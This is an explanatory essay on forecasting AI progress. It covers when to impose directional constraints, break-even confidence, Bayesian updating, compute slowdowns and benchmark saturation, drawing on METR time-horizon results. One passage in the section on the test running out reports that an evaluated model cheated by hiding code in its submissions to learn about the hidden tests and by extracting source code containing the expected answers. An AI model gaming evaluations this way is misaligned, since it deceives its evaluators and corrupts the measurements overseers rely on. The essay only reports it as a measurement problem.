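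The constraint can help more on a narrow benchmark where only a handful of comparable models have scores. If larger models really do better, but the true slope is only one standard error above zero, the estimated slope has a 16% chance of being negative. Requiring it to be non-negative would then cut its expected squared error by about a quarter. The same applies to comparisons within one family of three or four models, and to the price of a capability that only a few companies sell.

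## How strongly to hold the assumption, and when to drop it

Requiring a slope to be zero or higher on a benchmark with few test results improves the forecast if larger models do better on that benchmark, and makes it worse if they don't. Whether to impose the constraint therefore depends on how sure the forecaster is of the direction and how much the constraint could improve or worsen the forecast.

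### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the assumed direction is right, G the expected reduction in error if it is right, and L the expected increase in error if it is wrong. Imposing the constraint pays when

p · G > (1 − p) · L, or equivalently p > L / (G + L)

In the six-bin example, pooling cut the squared error by 0.02125 if success really fell with task length and added 0.00625 if the measured rises were real. Pooling therefore lowers the expected error if the forecaster's probability that success falls with task length is above 0.00625 / 0.0275, or about 23%. Even a forecaster who thinks success probably rises with task length could be right to pool.

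A forecaster who doesn't know the true rates can count only on the minimum gain of 0.00625, which puts the break-even at 50%. The break-even would be higher if the real rises were larger than the measured ones. If they were twice as large, the loss would triple and the break-even would move to 75%.

Squared error may also be the wrong way to measure how bad an error is. If missing a real reversal would be five times as bad as an equal error in the other direction, the original 23% becomes 60%.

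The break-even rises as data accumulate. Suppose the success rate either falls from 50% to 40% between two neighbouring bins, as the forecaster assumes, or rises from 40% to 50%. The table shows the average effect of pooling the bins whenever the measured rate rises, using a normal approximation.

| Runs per bin | Squared error removed if success falls | Squared error added if success rises | Break-even confidence |
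|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0033 | −0.0015 | None, since pooling helps either way |
| 50 | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0029 | 90% |
| 200 | 0.00005 | 0.0038 | 99% |

Pooling helps by removing noise, so it helps less as the number of runs grows. But if it flattens a real rise, more data doesn't remove the error, and the loss approaches 0.005. With 200 runs in each bin, the measured rates would show the correct order about 98% of the time, so even a forecaster who is 98% sure of the direction should drop the assumption and use the measured rates.

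### Updating on a contrary result

Confidence in a direction should also fall when results contradict it. A forecaster who is 95% sure that a benchmark score rises with model size has odds of 19 to 1. Suppose a larger model then scores lower, and such a drop is ten times as likely if the assumed direction is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster should divide the odds by ten, which gives 1.9 to 1, or about 66%.

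The same drop would lower a starting probability of 99% to 91%, and one of 80% to 29%. It would not change a starting probability of 100%, which is a good reason not to start there.

The factor of ten is the hard part to justify. It is the chance of seeing such a drop if the assumed direction is wrong, divided by the chance if it is right. A forecaster might estimate that a drop this large appears in 50% of comparisons if larger models aren't generally better and in 5% if they are. The 5% fits the reversal rates on narrow benchmarks. A drop well inside the measurement error would have a factor close to one and should change the forecaster's confidence in the direction very little.

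A second drop with the same factor would cut the confidence from 66% to 16%, but only if it were independent of the first. If both drops came from the same benchmark and the same faulty prompt, the second might have a factor of only 1.5, which would cut the confidence only to 56%.

At 66% confidence, the forecaster should still pool the six bins, where the break-even is 23%, but shouldn't constrain a new comparison with 100 runs per bin, where it is 90%. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the forecaster should compare the break-evens in the table with their confidence before seeing the results, because those break-evens average over results that have not come in yet. The 23% already takes the measured rates as given, so the forecaster should compare it with their confidence after seeing those rates.

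### Mixing the two forecasts

Someone who is 66% sure doesn't have to choose between a hard constraint and none. A soft constraint can be a weighted mix:

forecast = w · constrained forecast + (1 − w) · unconstrained forecast

Suppose a score has dropped from 60 to 57. Extending the trend gives 54 for the next model, while ignoring it gives 57. With a weight of w = 0.66 on ignoring the trend, the forecast is about 56. The penalty that turned scores of 60 and 58 into 59.3 and 58.7 was also a weighted average, with two thirds of the weight on the pooled value of 59.

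Setting w equal to the confidence minimizes the expected squared error if each forecast is the best available under its own assumption, but pooled rates often aren't the best available. In the six-bin example, the true rates fall steeply, so making two bins level corrects too little. The best weight there is 2.2 times the confidence, up to a maximum of 1, so full pooling is best from about 45% confidence upward. At 23% confidence the best weight is one half, so full pooling and no pooling have the same expected squared error.

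A forecaster can't know that 2.2 in advance. Using the confidence as the weight is a cautious default, and in the example it does only modestly worse than full pooling. At 66% confidence, its expected squared error is 0.0122, compared with 0.0095 for full pooling and 0.0213 for no pooling.

### When the direction reverses

A chart can seem to break an assumed trend because the direction has reversed, because the pace has changed, or because the test can no longer measure progress. Only a reversal is a reason to drop the directional prior.

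A trend has reversed if the outcome moves against the assumed direction by more than noise would explain, while the driver keeps rising and the scale of measurement stays the same. Ideally, several tests that don't share a flaw show the reversal. US nuclear construction costs met that standard, but a single bad year for solar modules would not.

Giving up the assumption means going back to the unconstrained forecast. The opposite constraint has to pass its own break-even test. After two independent drops, the forecaster who began at 95% is 84% sure that the original direction was wrong, but with 100 runs per bin, that isn't enough to justify the opposite constraint.

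### When the pace changes

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5 times a year. Growth since then has been much slower. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that compute had grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, a period that includes the fast years, and it puts growth after GPT-4 at about five times a year.

Over seven years, doubling every 3.4 months multiplies compute by 27 million, while fivefold annual growth multiplies it by 78,000. A forecaster who extrapolated the 2018 trend would have been too high by a factor of about 350, despite being right about the direction. After one year the gap is a factor of 2.3, which is about the typical error in some estimates of training compute. After two years it is 5.3, which is hard to miss. A forecaster could therefore have noticed the change within a couple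 of years, but only by checking the rate as well as the direction.

A change in the growth of compute should also change the growth of capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this for METR's time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. This gives

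growth of horizon = γ · (growth of training compute + r · growth of experimental compute)

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. They estimate γ at about 0.45 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so ten times the compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An estimate for OpenAI puts r, the return to experiments, at about 0.95. If both kinds of compute grow 4.5 times a year, the formula has the horizon doubling every 6.2 months, which is close to the record for 2019 to 2025. If the growth rate of compute halves, to about 2.1 times a year, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

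Whitfill and colleagues combined this with OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, under which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week of work, 50% success | 2 years |
| One month of work, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month of work, 80% success | 7 years |

Delays are longer for harder milestones because more doublings happen after the slowdown starts. If each of those doublings takes 6.2 extra months, a milestone two doublings past the start of the slowdown arrives about a year late, and one six doublings past it arrives about three years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length.

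The evidence for the model comes from only two families of AI models, though the relationship was close to a straight line in logarithms over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with a slight bend at the top. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for that bend, the delay to a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, so the delay depends heavily on a bend that is barely visible in their data. They describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

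Time horizons have instead grown faster since about 2024. At the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, they would have reached a work week in late 2027, but they got there by November 2026. Epoch AI's figures for AI chip sales show no matching jump. That is evidence against strict proportionality, or at least for a large one-off gain from reasoning training.

The model also leaves out the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, because it treats compute as the only limit on research. Adding human researchers as a second input gives nearly the same answer, with halved compute growth cutting horizon growth by about 45%. But METR's November assessment attributed most of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI, an effect the model excludes by assumption.

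None of this tests the slowdown, which was not due for another year or more. The predicted direction will probably hold, but the delays would be shorter at the present pace. With the horizon at 40 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, halving the growth rate now would delay a one-month horizon by about 7 months and a one-year horizon by about 20 months.

### When the test runs out

A test stops measuring progress when the best models pass nearly everything in it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR needs both tasks a model can solve and tasks it can't, so that the results set lower and upper bounds on the model's ability.

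Suppose six successive models take a test of 100 equally hard tasks, and each is better than the last by the same amount (one unit of log-odds). Their expected scores are 50, 73, 88, 95, 98 and 99. Ability rises steadily, but a chart of the scores looks like a plateau. It can even look like a reversal, because the sixth model has about a 13% chance of scoring below the fifth, while the second has less than a 0.1% chance of scoring below the first.

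Over several months, METR's task suite became too easy to measure the newest models well. In January 2026, METR (2026) more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but had measured human times for only five of them. The next month, METR (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated in a progress report. Small choices in the analysis then began to affect the results more. In a March note, METR (2026) explained that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. The warning about measurements above 16 hours followed on May 8, and Fithian notes that the chart ended that month with Claude Mythos.

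As the measure saturated here, its intervals became very wide and then new points stopped, but there was never a visible plateau. Anyone who read the end of the series as a slowdown could have checked another measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the record rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November.

Cheating also made the suite harder to use. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on its standard agent software. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Opus 5.5 on just five tasks, which included training a small language model quickly in a low-budget contest and rating a set of conceptual arguments.

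Kinniment and colleagues published the replacement on November 20, with results on longer and more open-ended tasks. These restored the time-horizon trend for work that a computer can check. For work that takes judgement, the new measurements are much coarser. According to Newsroom America, METR rated the best attempts at designing an AI evaluation "clearly below the bar" a year ago and those of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The two ratings show the direction of the trend, but they aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

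Joining an old series to a new one can make the pace of progress appear to change when it hasn't. Many possible replacements for METR's suite wouldn't use human hours at all, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. Even hours can mislead, since a new suite may contain a flat stretch in difficulty like the one Fithian found in the old one. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have timed the harder tasks, which would bias the doubling time and can't be checked without more data from METR. The safest way to join two suites is to run several of the same models on both and compare the rates of progress on each over the period in which the suites overlap.

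### A monitoring routine

Forecasters should decide what would change their minds before the results arrive, because almost any disappointing result can be explained away afterwards. Signals for the three cases might look like this:

| Case | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Scores fall by more than measurement error on at least two unrelated tests while the driver rises | Update the confidence and reduce the weight on the constraint |
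| Change of pace | Two results in a row fall outside the 80% forecast interval on the same side | Re-estimate the rate and keep the direction |
| Test running out | The upper end of a confidence interval is more than five times the lower end, or the best model solves most of the hardest tasks | Stop fitting the newest points and find a harder test |

Signals like these can also occur by chance. If forecasts are well calibrated and their errors are independent, eight results in a year have about a 12% chance of including two in a row outside the interval on the same side. Requiring three in a row cuts that to about 1%, but delays noticing a real change. The interval rule would have flagged METR's suite in February 2026, when the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than 12 times the lower end. That was almost three months before METR's own warning, though it is easy to pick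 a threshold that works on a known case.

A forecast by ryan_greenblatt shows how a signal can change the estimated pace of progress without calling its direction into question. Some arguments had pointed to very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by about August. GPT-5 came out that month at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and ryan_greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so the lower estimate of the pace needed revising too.

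That is why a review date is useful even when no signal has gone off. A review every three months is reasonable for a series that doubles every four months, while a cost series that changes by 10% a year needs only an annual review. Each review should cover the confidence in the direction, the estimated rate, and whether the test still has tasks that the best models fail.

Each time forecasters override the rule, they should record the date, the forecast with and without the override, the reason and, later, the outcome. Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are nearly such a record. In March, when the test was nearing the limit of what it could measure, she raised her median from 24 hours to over 100 after a measurement whose number she said she did not take literally. The November figure of about 40 hours is closer to her first forecast, so the revision has so far made her forecast worse.

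One override can't show whether a forecaster's judgement adds anything. If overrides were equally likely to help or hurt, eight or more out of ten would make the forecast worse about 5% of the time. A forecaster with eight bad overrides out of ten should start following the rule.
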